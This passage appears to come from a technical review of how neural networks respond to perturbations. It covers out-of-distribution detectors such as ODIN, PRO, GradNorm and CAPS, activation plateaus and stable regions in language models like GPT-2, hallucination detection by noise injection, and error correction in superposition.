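where g is a confidence score such as the largest softmax probability. PRO searches for this minimum with gradient signs, as ODIN does, but moves the other way.

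To first order, the two observations conflict. A step of ε along the signs of the gradient raises g by ε‖∇g‖₁, and the reverse step lowers it by the same amount, so the image whose score rises more under the first step should also fall more under the reverse step.

Both claims can be true because the two methods measure different quantities. For example, suppose a network with two classes is given one familiar image and one unfamiliar image, and a step of the same size changes the top logit's lead twice as much on the familiar image.

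| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the top logit | 4.60 | 0.85 |
| Change in the lead, up or down | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Rise in the score at T = 1,000 | 0.00015 | 0.000075 |
| Top probability at T = 1, before the step | 0.990 | 0.701 |
| Top probability at T = 1, after a step down | 0.982 | 0.634 |
| Fall in the probability | 0.008 | 0.066 |

With the same network and images, the familiar image gains twice as much as the unfamiliar one at the high temperature, but the unfamiliar image loses eight times as much probability at T = 1. This loss is larger because the unfamiliar image's probability lies on the steep part of the softmax curve.

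Saturation may not be the only reason, since PRO also performed well with a temperature-scaled score. PRO takes finite steps, which can reveal curvature that the first-order formula leaves out. If an unfamiliar image's score is at a narrow peak, ODIN's step would raise it only slightly, while PRO's steps would lower it a lot.

Chen and colleagues expected adversarial training to widen the difference, because it trains the network to keep the loss low on perturbed familiar images. If the network predicts the right class and its expected worst-case loss on these images is below E, its expected worst-case confidence on them is above e^(−E), but there is no such guarantee for unfamiliar images.

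PRO reduced the average FPR95 of the plain softmax score from 37.2 to 31.4 percent on the standard network and from 32.9 to 26.4 percent on an adversarially trained one. The gains were largest on the datasets closest to CIFAR-10. On the standard network, FPR95 fell from 53.1 to 38.2 percent for CIFAR-100 but rose from 23.6 to 28.7 percent for MNIST digits. On that network, a detector that uses only the distance to the nearest training activations, with no perturbation, averaged 27.5 percent, better than every version of PRO.

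### Gradients with respect to the weights

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, which uses gradients without perturbing anything. GradNorm computes the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the classes and the network's prediction, then takes the gradient of that divergence with respect to the weights. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and is higher on familiar images.

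For the last layer, this sum splits into two factors. If h is the activation entering that layer, p_j the probability of class j and C the number of classes, then

score = Σ|h_i| × Σ|p_j − 1/C|

The first factor is the total size of the activation, and the second is how far the prediction is from uniform. The score therefore combines activation size and confidence, and contains no information about how noise would travel through the layers.

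The direction of the difference means little here, because it can reverse when the target changes. If the predicted class replaces the uniform distribution as the target, the second factor becomes 2(1 − p), where p is the top probability. Suppose there are ten classes, and a confident prediction gives 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the others, while an unsure prediction gives 0.28 to one and 0.08 to each of the others. With the uniform target, the second factor is 1.62 for the confident prediction and 0.36 for the unsure one. With the predicted class as the target, it is 0.18 for the confident prediction and 1.44 for the unsure one. Their measurements also showed larger gradients on unfamiliar images when the predicted class was the target.

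On a ResNet trained on ImageNet, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 54.7 percent using gradients from the last layer, compared with 71.0 percent for the best detector based on outputs alone. Gradients from earlier layers worked less well, with an FPR95 of 73.5 percent for the first block and 65.1 percent for the fourth.

### Looking at hidden activations

*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) used perturbations to train a detector of unfamiliar inputs rather than to test each input. It worked with object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around the objects in a picture and name them. The method has three stages.

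1. For every object in the training images, collect the activations of four layers where a residual connection meets batch normalization.
2. Perturb the images with an adversarial attack and collect the same activations again.
3. Train a small network to tell the two sets apart, and use its output on new images as the OOD score.

SAFE reduced FPR95 on unfamiliar objects in OpenImages from 48.3 to 17.7 percent, with everyday photographs from PASCAL-VOC as the familiar data. The previous best method required retraining the object detector.

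The choice of layers mattered. With a ResNet-50, the four layers gave an FPR95 of 20.1 percent, all 60 convolutional layers gave 26.7 percent, and random sets of 16 other layers averaged 66.1 percent. Wilson and colleagues call the four layers "sensitive", meaning that they preserve differences between inputs. A layer that maps very different images to the same activation can't help a detector tell them apart. Batch normalization adds a second signal because it uses statistics from the training data, which can produce abnormally large values on other images.

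SAFE doesn't perturb unfamiliar objects, so it can't show that they are more sensitive. Its success shows that attacked familiar objects and unperturbed unfamiliar ones look similar in these layers.

Two recent methods change the activation itself. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, compute how strongly each coordinate of a late activation affects the predicted class's logit. They set the 5 percent most influential coordinates to zero and estimate the new logits from the gradient:

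y′ ≈ y + (∇_F y)ᵀ ΔF

where F is the activation, ΔF the change and y the logits. The score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the new logits. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the same score without the deletion had an average FPR95 of 26.6 percent, and the deletion reduced it to 7.9 percent. With CIFAR-100, it fell from 68.5 to 23.2 percent.

Gu and colleagues argue that confidence on an unfamiliar image often depends on a few coordinates that happen to be active, while confidence on a familiar image depends on more coordinates. Under their approximation, the drop in the predicted logit is the sum of each deleted coordinate's value times the logit's slope with respect to that coordinate. The method therefore measures how much an answer depends on a few coordinates, which is different from how well it resists noise spread over all of them.

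Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, do the reverse by adding evidence for the predicted class. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an image transformer and found the 20 directions most active for each class. For a new image, their method, CAPS, adds the predicted class's combined direction to the final layer's activation and records the change in that class's logit. The change is larger on unfamiliar images.

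Only a normalization step and the classifier's weights come after h, so the change has a simple form. If the coordinates of h and of v each average to zero, then for a small step β

Δℓ ≈ (β/σ) [w·v − (h·v)(w·h)/‖h‖²]

where w holds the classifier's weights for the predicted class and σ is the standard deviation of h's coordinates. If h already points along v, the two terms cancel. Adding v only lengthens the activation, and normalization removes the extra length. If h is at right angles to v, the second term vanishes and the logit changes by the full βw·v/σ.

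CAPS therefore measures alignment with the predicted class. As in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, no layer can filter the perturbation.

In two of the three medical datasets, the unfamiliar images were of the same kind as the training images but showed disease classes held out of training, such as two conditions in retinal scans. CAPS reached an AUROC of 93.7 percent on the retinal scans and 95.3 percent on tissue slides, ahead of all twelve competing methods. On endoscopy images, with only 800 training images per class, it reached 79.6 percent, while a method based on distances between activations reached 84.1 percent.

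| Method | What changes | Quantity measured | Which inputs respond more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | The image, to raise the score | Log of the top probability at high temperature | Familiar |
| PRO | The image, to lower the score | Softmax-based confidence | Unfamiliar |
| GradNorm | Nothing (slope for the last weights) | Divergence from a uniform prediction | Familiar |
| SAFE | Familiar training images, by attack | Activations of four layers | Not compared |
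| Gradient Short-Circuit | A late activation, by deleting coordinates | Combined size of the logits | Unfamiliar |
| CAPS | The final activation, along a class direction | Logit of the predicted class | Unfamiliar |

### Where the perturbation stops helping

ODIN's weakest result, reported in the original paper, came from a test in which only the classes were new. Liang and colleagues randomly split CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training and 20 held-out classes. On the held-out classes, ODIN reduced a DenseNet's FPR95 only from 84.1 to 81.1 percent. It reduced the same network's FPR95 from 72.9 to 22.7 percent on TinyImageNet crops.

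Image preparation also had a large effect. For a DenseNet trained on all of CIFAR-100, ODIN's FPR95 was 17.3 percent on cropped TinyImageNet pictures and 44.3 percent on shrunken ones. Much of ODIN's success therefore seems to depend on differences in framing and scale rather than on new classes.

Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, varied the strength of ODIN's perturbation for several detectors on a network trained on CIFAR-10. The right strength improved detection of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, but on three other datasets, including TinyImageNet, the best strength was zero. The perturbation also made every detector worse at finding the network's mistakes on familiar images. Corbière's network had an unusual training objective that keeps logits small, which may have put ODIN at a disadvantage. However, ODIN also made detection worse on SVHN in Chen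 and colleagues' comparison, raising FPR95 from 25.8 to 68.6 percent.

Wrong labels in the training data also remove the benefit. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 classifiers on clean and mislabelled data and tested 20 detectors on each. To isolate the perturbation's effect, they fixed ODIN's temperature at 1 and let an automatic procedure choose the perturbation strength. The more labels were wrong, the more often the procedure chose no perturbation. This may be because inconsistent labels weaken the alignment between familiar activations and the weights, as random labels did in Arora and colleagues' experiment, but the study did not test this.

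Even with correct labels, the way a network is trained affects how well a detector works on it. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors, including ODIN and GradNorm, on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. The particular pairing of network and detector explained 21 percent of the variance in AUROC, far more than either the network or the detector alone. The type of unfamiliar data explained 34 percent.

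GradNorm performed at or near its best on the network trained with the original recipe. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers have unintentionally tuned many detectors to such networks. Newer recipes that blend training images narrow the range of the largest logits, so those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. A difference in sensitivity that depends on the training recipe can't be a general property of unfamiliar inputs.

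### What follows for the features

A detector needs only one number that differs between familiar and unfamiliar images, and the network's confidence is often enough. To show that sensitivity to a small perturbation adds information beyond confidence, researchers have to compare images on which the network is equally confident.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made such a comparison for a related task, finding a classifier's mistakes. They applied six mild changes to each image, including rotation, blur and Gaussian noise, and recorded whether the predicted class stayed the same. If a change flips the prediction, then

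γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

where γ is the lead of the top logit over the runner-up and Δ is the change in the logits. A flip therefore depends on the original lead and on how far the logits move. The unperturbed output already gives the lead, so the test can add information only if the logits move further on mistakes than on correct answers with the same lead.

On clean images with a fixed lead, the size of the movement identified mistakes barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.515. The full consistency score did worse than softmax confidence and took 8 to 15 times as much computation. The score was more useful where confidence was misleading. Under a weak adversarial attack, it separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence.

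Many detectors confuse familiar images that the network misclassifies with unfamiliar images. In Krumpl and colleagues' study, the plain softmax score separated correctly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 90.7 percent, but this fell to 67.7 percent when the familiar images were misclassified. A detector that compares correlations between units at many depths scored 89.7 percent in both cases. The second result is better evidence that hidden activations indicate unfamiliarity separately from the network's uncertainty, although the detector uses no perturbation.

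ODIN provides the most relevant evidence on sensitivity itself, because Liang and colleagues compared gradients for familiar and unfamiliar images with equal scores. In the networks they tested, a perturbation chosen to raise the score had a larger effect on the output when the image was familiar. Together with the alignment that CAPS measures, this fits the view that trained weights amplify familiar signals more than unfamiliar ones. Neither result shows how much random noise the hidden layers would remove, because ODIN perturbs the image in the direction that most affects the score and CAPS bypasses nearly all the layers.

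## How far can a language model's activations be moved before its output changes?

A language model's activation can often move a long way in a random direction before the output changes much. In GPT-2 small, turning an early activation by up to about 40 degrees hardly affected the predicted probabilities. This region of little change is called an activation plateau. Plateaus surround activations from real text but not random vectors, and they develop during training. It isn't known whether they are narrower around activations from unfamiliar text. Here, "feature" means a direction taken from a sparse autoencoder. Measurements that don't mention features are of whole activations, usually at one token position.

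### Turning an activation by 40 degrees

Heimersheim and Mendel moved GPT-2 small's activations in random directions just before the second of its twelve layers. They started from either real activations, taken from snippets of web text, or random ones drawn from a normal distribution.

When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated a real activation without changing its length, the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the rotation barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They found no such flat range when they started from random activations. Real and random activations also differed when they compared late-layer activations instead of predictions.

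An angle of 40 degrees is a large disturbance. Let x be the activation, θ the angle and u a vector of length 1 at right angles to x. The turned activation is

x′ = x cos θ + ‖x‖ u sin θ

and its squared distance from x is

‖x′ − x‖² = ‖x‖² [(1 − cos θ)² + sin² θ] = 2‖x‖² (1 − cos θ) = 4‖x‖² sin²(θ/2)

The distance is therefore 2 sin(θ/2) times the length of the activation. For 40 degrees, this is 2 × 0.342, or about 0.68 times the length. The noise that Arora and colleagues injected into their image classifier was only 0.10 times the activation's length.

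The distance is also large compared with the spread between texts. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, by Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, reports that activations at the same layer typically have a length of about 56, and that two activations from different snippets are about 40 apart on average, or 0.71 of that length. A random perturbation can therefore be nearly as large as the distance between two snippets' activations and have little effect on the output. Moving one snippet's activation that far towards another's would roughly replace the first with the second, so a perturbation's effect depends on its direction as well as its size.

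Part of the flat stretch comes from the KL divergence itself. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change in the logits. If the logits moved in exact proportion to the perturbation, the divergence a quarter of the way along would be only about a sixteenth of its final value, so the curve would look flat at first. Giglemiani and colleagues saw a step-shaped curve even when they perturbed the activation after the last layer, with no later layers to filter the perturbation. When they instead measured the distance between final-layer activations, the curve rose steadily from the start and then jumped, so the model still responds to perturbations within a plateau, but only weakly.

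The 40-degree figure is not a constant of the model either. Giglemiani and colleagues moved 1,000 real activations in a straight line towards random ones. On average, the KL divergence rose most steeply at a perturbation length of about 29, and the distance between final-layer activations rose most steeply at about 26. Both lengths are roughly half that of a typical activation.

Whole answers may tolerate less noise than a single prediction. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) reports the accuracy of several models with noise added to their hidden activations. When the noise was 0.2 times the activation's length, which turns the activation by about 11 degrees, accuracy stayed within 2 to 5 percent of its level without noise. As the noise grew stronger, accuracy fell steeply and then levelled off near chance.

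### Moving from one text to another

Instead of adding random noise, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the activation of one prompt step by step towards that of another. Let A and B be the activations of the two prompts after the first layer, at the last token. They replaced A with a mixture and measured how far the final activation moved:

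d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Here F is the remaining layers, applied to the first prompt, and α runs from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. To compare the curves, they divided d(α) by d(1), the distance at the end of the path.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" replacing "very". In Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, the curve for such pairs was flat at both ends with a sharp jump in between. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the two activations lie in different stable regions, within which the output hardly changes.

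For a pair that differed only in whether the text said "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. The paper takes this as a sign that both activations lie in the same region. Dividing by d(1) hides the absolute change, so a straight line does not necessarily mean high sensitivity. If the output moves by 2 units in total along one path and by 100 along another, both curves still end at 1.

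Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was generally steeper in larger models. Untrained models had nearly straight curves, and so no stable regions. The jump became steeper as training went on, but stopped steepening earlier in the one-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the seven-billion-parameter one.

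A steeper median curve could mean that the models had formed more regions or that the borders between them had sharpened. To find out which, Janiak and colleagues coloured flat slices through three real activations according to which of the three outputs each point produced. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. During training, patches of solid colour appeared and their borders sharpened, and in a few slices an existing patch seemed to split.

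Stable regions appear to be much larger than the pieces on which a network is nearly linear. Along a path from one prompt to another, hundreds or thousands of gates in Qwen2-0.5B's last layer changed sign, although the path seemed to cross only one border between stable regions. A gate is a unit that controls how much another unit passes on, and its change of sign is comparable to a ReLU switching on or off. The number of such switches, which Novak and colleagues counted in image classifiers, is evidently a poor guide to how many stable regions a path crosses.

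Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026) found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They turned activations towards chosen directions instead of moving between prompts, which may explain the difference.

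Unlike a random network in the ordered phase, a trained language model can shrink small differences around one activation and still keep the activations of two different prompts far apart.

### Can researchers build an activation that has a plateau?

A real activation might have a plateau simply because it contains the right kinds of features. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this by building synthetic activations from a sparse autoencoder's latents, the directions whose weighted sum approximates an activation. The real GPT-2 activations in their sample used about 21 latents on average, with the strongest accounting for about half of the total and the second strongest for about a tenth.

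They used three recipes, each of which started from the latents and weights of a real activation:

- The random recipe replaced every latent with a randomly chosen one and kept the weights.
- The baseline recipe chose replacements that are active about as often as the originals.
- The structured recipe also imitated the angles between the strongest latent and the others.

First, they pushed real activations towards each kind of target and recorded where the final activation changed fastest. This jump came earlier for real targets than for random ones. To compare the distributions of jump positions, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

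| Target of the perturbation | Average length at the steepest rise | KS distance from real targets, fixed steps | KS distance from real targets, steps scaled to the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Structured recipe | 21.7 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Baseline recipe | 24.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Random recipe | 25.7 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Random activation | 26.2 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

When steps have a fixed length, the structured recipe resembles real activations most closely, but its targets also lie closer to the starting point than the baseline recipe's. When each step instead covers one percent of the path, most of the structured recipe's advantage disappears, and the random recipe scores slightly better. Much of the apparent benefit of structure therefore comes from the shorter distance to the targets. All three recipes still resemble real activations far more than random vectors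 do.

In a second experiment, Giglemiani and colleagues pushed the synthetic activations towards random ones and recorded how large the perturbation had to be to move the final activation by 20. Real activations required the largest perturbations. Structured ones required about the same size as random vectors, and baseline ones required the smallest.

When the autoencoder took apart a real activation and rebuilt it with the same latents, the rebuilt activation had a plateau, so the autoencoder's errors don't explain the failure. The particular combination of latents must matter, including perhaps which ones tend to occur together, a property none of the recipes imitated. An activation made of familiar features in an unfamiliar combination can therefore lack a plateau. This is the closest these artificial activations come to unfamiliar text, though there may be no text that produces such combinations.

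### Where plateaus arise

In 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim traced plateaus through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. They also moved an activation from one prompt's value to another's, for example from "The house was big" to "The house was in", but along a curved path that kept it from becoming unusually short midway. At each later layer, they measured the resulting activation's relative distance to those of the two original prompts.

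The plateaus formed gradually, with each layer flattening the ends of the curve a little more and making the jump between them steeper. The curve's sharpness depended most on the number of layers between the disturbance and the measurement, though early layers sharpened it somewhat more than late ones.

Weak effects in individual layers can add up. Let t be the position between the two activations, from 0 to 1, and suppose that each layer turns t into 3t² − 2t³, which pulls points towards the nearer end. After three layers, points that started at 0.30 and 0.45 are at 0.04 and 0.34, while points that started at 0.55 and 0.70 are at 0.66 and 0.96. The outer two points have almost reached the ends, while the middle two have gone from 0.10 apart to 0.33 apart. The same layers therefore absorb small disturbances near the ends and amplify them near the border at 0.5.

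To find out which part of the layer is responsible for the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one part at a time. When they replaced the attention output at every layer with its average over all steps of the path, the plateaus changed little. When they froze the MLP outputs in the same way, the plateaus disappeared.

Attention wasn't the main cause of the plateaus in the prompts tested with GPT-2 Large, but it could produce one in other cases. Shinkle points out that attention uses a softmax to decide which tokens to read from, and a softmax can switch abruptly. In a constructed example, a path between two vectors that attend to different tokens produced a very plateau-like output.

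Normalization doesn't seem necessary for the plateaus either, since a version of the model without normalization layers had almost the same ones. But that version began as an ordinary GPT-2 and then received further training, so a model that never had normalization might behave differently.

The MLPs' Jacobians fit this account. Their Frobenius norm was low near the two prompts and peaked at the border. More MLP units' outputs also changed sign per unit of distance at the border than elsewhere on the path. This resembles what Novak and colleagues found around training digits.

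In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca and Török (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They calculated the Jacobians of a transformer's parts exactly and found that both attention and the MLPs expand perturbations, while normalization and the residual connections counteract this. During long generation, nearby sequences of activations moved apart in sudden jumps.

The two results can both be true. An MLP can expand small changes on average and still expand them less near a real activation than at a border. The plateau experiments also follow only one token position through a single forward pass. When a model writes a long text, a small disturbance needs to change only one token for the rest of the text to differ, which would produce the kind of jump that Jaca and Török describe.

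### A random activation is not an unfamiliar text

Comparing real activations with random ones is different from comparing familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar text usually consists of familiar tokens and, unlike a random vector, passes through the model's embedding and first layer before reaching the disturbed layer.

The difference between a strange sentence and a random vector matters more because Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed the residual stream after only one layer. At that point, an activation probably still reflects mainly the current token and its immediate context. A random vector is already unusual there, while a strange sentence could look ordinary until later layers combine its words.

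Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran most of their tests on five-token snippets of English web text, but repeated them with Chinese Wikipedia and computer code. The pattern they were studying in how the model responds to different directions held for all sources. They did not report whether plateaus were wider for one source than for another. Chinese text and code are also common in training data, so neither is clearly unfamiliar to such models.

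Their measure would need changes to settle the question. They define the plateau-breaking angle as the smallest angle at which the activation at the second-to-last layer has moved by a threshold amount. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the smaller of their two largest responses. They had first tried a single threshold for all directions, but when they measured responses by KL divergence, some directions were about 70 times as sensitive as others. Because the adaptive threshold scales with the response, a text that makes the whole model twice as sensitive could leave the plateau-breaking angle unchanged. Comparing texts would require an absolute threshold, or one based on the normal spread between texts of the same kind.

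### What happens when the wording becomes unfamiliar?

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on internal representations of unfamiliar text. The study tested whether ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, still distinguish true from false statements as the wording becomes less like their training data.

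Two of the three methods use a trained probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activation at the last token of a statement and predicts whether the statement is true. One probe is linear and the other is a small neural network. The third method, P(True), prompts the model to judge the statement and compares the probabilities of the answers "true" and "false".

They changed the statements by adding typing errors or stray punctuation, inverting the word order, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar a version was, they used the model's perplexity:

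PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(u_i | u_1, …, u_{i−1}))

where u_1 to u_N are the tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model gave the actual tokens a probability of 1/20 on average (the geometric mean). In OLMo models, whose training data are public, perplexity correlated closely with how often the statements' word sequences occurred in those data.

On the simplest set of original statements, all three methods separated true from false with an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B. Separation fell as perplexity rose, and the same trend appeared on three harder sets of questions. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline shows that the information had become harder to extract from the activations, not just that old probes fail on new wording.

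On questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, separation started higher but fell about as quickly as on the full set of questions. Larger models weren't consistently more robust. In one comparison of neural-network probes, Llama 3.1 70B declined fastest and Gemma-3 4B hardly declined at all.

Unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, doesn't fully predict the damage. Translating statements barely raised their perplexity but damaged separation more than their perplexity would predict. Negation affected neither perplexity nor the neural-network probe. Topics with higher perplexity also weren't always more fragile. Statements about electrical engineering started out less familiar but withstood further changes well, while those about US history could degrade sharply.

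Some of the decline may come from lost information rather than unfamiliar wording. A typing error in a name or date can make the statement's claim unclear, and machine translation can alter its meaning. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that the typing errors and punctuation are cruder than the unusual phrasing people really use.

The experiment measures how rewording changes the activations, not how the reworded activations respond to further noise, so its link to plateaus is indirect. If the activations for true and false statements are closer together after rewording, the same amount of noise would mix them up more easily, even if the layers filtered it as well as before.

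*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) varies the familiarity of the disturbance instead. It tests whether models change their judgments of what is true after being given other statements to assume. Unfamiliar synthetic statements generally made these judgments less stable than familiar fictional ones did, especially in the models' answers. However, the statements being judged were not themselves less familiar.

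### Are wrong answers easier to disturb?

Other studies inject noise into language models to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. These studies compare right and wrong answers rather than familiar and unfamiliar texts. The two distinctions overlap because a model is more likely to be wrong about things that rarely appeared in its training data.

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B-chat 1,319 school mathematics problems. They added random numbers between 0 and 0.07 to the MLP activations of layers 20 to 32. In each run, every layer received the same noise, because independent noise in different layers could partly cancel in the residual stream. They generated ten answers per problem and always chose the most probable next token, so only the noise could make the answers differ.

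The answers varied more when the majority answer was wrong. Noise also improved a standard detector that samples several answers and measures how much they disagree. The detector's AUROC rose from 71.6 to 76.1 percent, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 24 percent.

This looks like weaker noise resistance on difficult problems, but confidence could explain much of it, as it did in Kalita and Singh's image classifiers. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues did not compare problems on which the model was equally confident. However, disagreement caused by noise had a correlation of only 0.58 with disagreement caused by ordinary sampling, so the noise added some information.

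Confident errors allow a better test, because the model is as sure of them as it is of facts. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, define "stubborn" hallucinations as false answers that stay stable when a little noise enters the embeddings. Output stability therefore can't distinguish them from facts. Instead, they compute the gradient g of the loss on the model's own answer, with respect to the weights of the last layer, and compare it with and without noise:

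S = ‖g_clean‖ (1 − cos(g_clean, g_noisy))

The score was higher for stubborn errors than for facts. It correlated at 0.855 with the sharpest curvature of the loss, which was on average 2.5 times as large for the errors as for the facts. But the score's first factor depends on confidence, as in GradNorm, because the gradient for the model's own answer shrinks as the probability of that answer approaches 1. A small remaining difference in confidence could therefore raise the score even if noise travels through the layers in the same way for both groups.

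*False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) measured the response of hidden activations more directly. In three open-weight models, small perturbations did not systematically move the activations more for confident errors than for confident correct answers. This conflicts with the idea that false beliefs are fragile, but not necessarily with Liew and colleagues' result, because the gradient with respect to the weights can change even if the activations hardly move.

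Okutomi's result is also only weak evidence that unfamiliar text has equally wide plateaus, because some confident errors are common misconceptions that a model may have read many times. In those cases both the sentence and the wrong answer are familiar, so there is no reason to expect the activation to be unstable.

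## Do networks correct errors in their own activations?

Language models seem to correct some errors in their own activations. Their layers can remove part of a disturbance, rather than only making it relatively smaller as the activations grow. The models also respond slightly more to changes along directions that represent a concept than to mixtures of such changes, as one theory of error correction predicts. It is less clear that they correct errors because their features overlap, since small image classifiers develop similar plateaus with only a few classes to keep apart. Here, "feature" means a direction in activation space, and measurements that don't mention features are of whole activations.

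### Why overlapping features need correction

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. A layer can represent more than d features if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement known as superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, write such an activation as

a = Σ f_k φ_k

where φ_k is the direction of feature k, and f_k is 1 if the feature is present in the input and 0 if it is absent. In the simplest case, a later layer reads feature k by taking the dot product of a and φ_k. If all directions had length 1 and were at right angles, the result would be exactly f_k. When they overlap, every other feature that is present adds a small error, called interference.

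For example, eleven directions of length 1 fit into ten dimensions in such a way that ten of them have dot products of −0.1 with one another and 0.1 with the eleventh, C. Suppose two of the ten, A and B, are present and everything else is absent. A and B then each read 0.9, C reads 0.2, and the other eight read −0.2. A rounding function that Hänni and colleagues use can clean this up:

round(x) = 3 [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

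It outputs 0 for anything up to 1/3 and 1 for anything from 2/3 upwards, and rises linearly in between. The readings for A and B become exactly 1, and all the others become 0. If the layer then writes A and B back into ten dimensions, the interference returns, but it starts again at 0.2 instead of adding to older errors.

The method works only if few features are present at once. When seven of the ten are present, each of those seven reads 0.4, which rounds to 0.2. Feature C is absent but reads 0.7, which rounds to 1.

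One layer can often tolerate some interference, but many layers in a row may not. Hänni and colleagues show that a single layer can compute whether both features in a pair are present, for far more pairs than it has units. Stacking such layers directly can make the error grow exponentially. An error of 0.05 that doubled at every layer would reach 0.8 after four layers, almost the strength of a real feature.

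In this construction, an error-correcting layer therefore follows each computing layer. It reads every feature, writes each one it detects into a small random set of units as 1 or −1, and rounds each unit to a nearby whole number between −2 and 2. It fails if the incoming interference is too large or if too many of the features present share a unit. Otherwise, a network d units wide can work with roughly d^1.5 features at a time over a very large number of layers.

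The proof applies to very wide networks whose features are either fully present or absent. It shows that error correction makes long computations in superposition possible, but not that every network computing in superposition must use it.

### Which disturbances should matter most?

The rounding function also predicts how an error-correcting network should respond to noise. Suppose C and another absent feature, D, both read 0 and have perpendicular directions. A push of length r along C raises C's reading by r, so it has no effect until r reaches 0.33. A push halfway between C and D raises each reading by only r/√2, so it has no effect until r reaches 0.47. A random push in 4,096 dimensions typically changes any one reading by about r/64.

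The network should therefore be most sensitive along pure feature directions, less along mixtures of them, and least along generic directions. Attenuation by aligned weights doesn't predict this order. If a linear layer responds equally strongly to C and D, and the two responses are at right angles, it responds just as strongly to their mixture.

### Would any well-behaved network show plateaus?

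Heimersheim and Mendel linked the plateaus they found in GPT-2 to error correction in superposition. A commenter on their report objected that any network that behaves correctly should show plateaus, with or without superposition. One of the authors agreed that the plateaus can't distinguish a network with superposition from one without, but argued that "correct behaviour" doesn't explain how the network manages to be insensitive.

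The reply considered simpler mechanisms. A model's top answer can stay the same just because it had a large lead, but the KL divergence should still show the change in probabilities. The final conversion of activations into probabilities might also hide the disturbance. In a trial run, however, disturbing GPT-2's twelfth layer instead of its second removed the difference between pushes towards real and random activations, so that difference must arise in the layers between.

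Work on image classifiers lends the objection more weight. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, measured how much a network enlarges a tiny region around an input:

magnification = √det(JᵀJ)

where J is the Jacobian from the input to a hidden layer. If a network stretches one direction threefold and halves another, for example, it magnifies areas by 1.5. For layers with fewer dimensions than the input, they multiplied only the nonzero stretching factors.

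The simplest networks tested had two inputs and learned to separate two classes along a wavy line. Magnification had no clear relation to this line before training, but was highest near it afterwards. Similarly, when a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 was given blends of a horse photograph and a frog photograph, magnification was low near the two originals and high near the boundary between the classes. This difference grew from block to block. Blends of three correctly classified images from the same class showed no such rise in magnification.

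This resembles the plateaus in language models, where sensitivity is low around real inputs and rises steeply at the border between them. But a network that separates two classes has little need to crowd many features into one layer, so plateaus alone are weak evidence for superposition. Most of the measurements come from blended images, though ambiguous digits from a generative model also had higher magnification on average than clean ones.

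Sensitivity to particular directions is a sharper test. Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that GPT-2 was more sensitive along certain directions than along random ones. Heimersheim later came to doubt this result, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and purely random vectors don't reflect this.

### Pure directions against mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoided part of this problem by comparing feature directions with mixtures of them. They rotated activations at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B without changing their length, and took the median response over 30 short texts. For each pair of directions, they found the angle at which the plateau broke for each direction alone and for a range of mixtures of the two.

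Their model of the response to a perturbation v is

R(v) = F(Σ w_i |f_i · v|^p)

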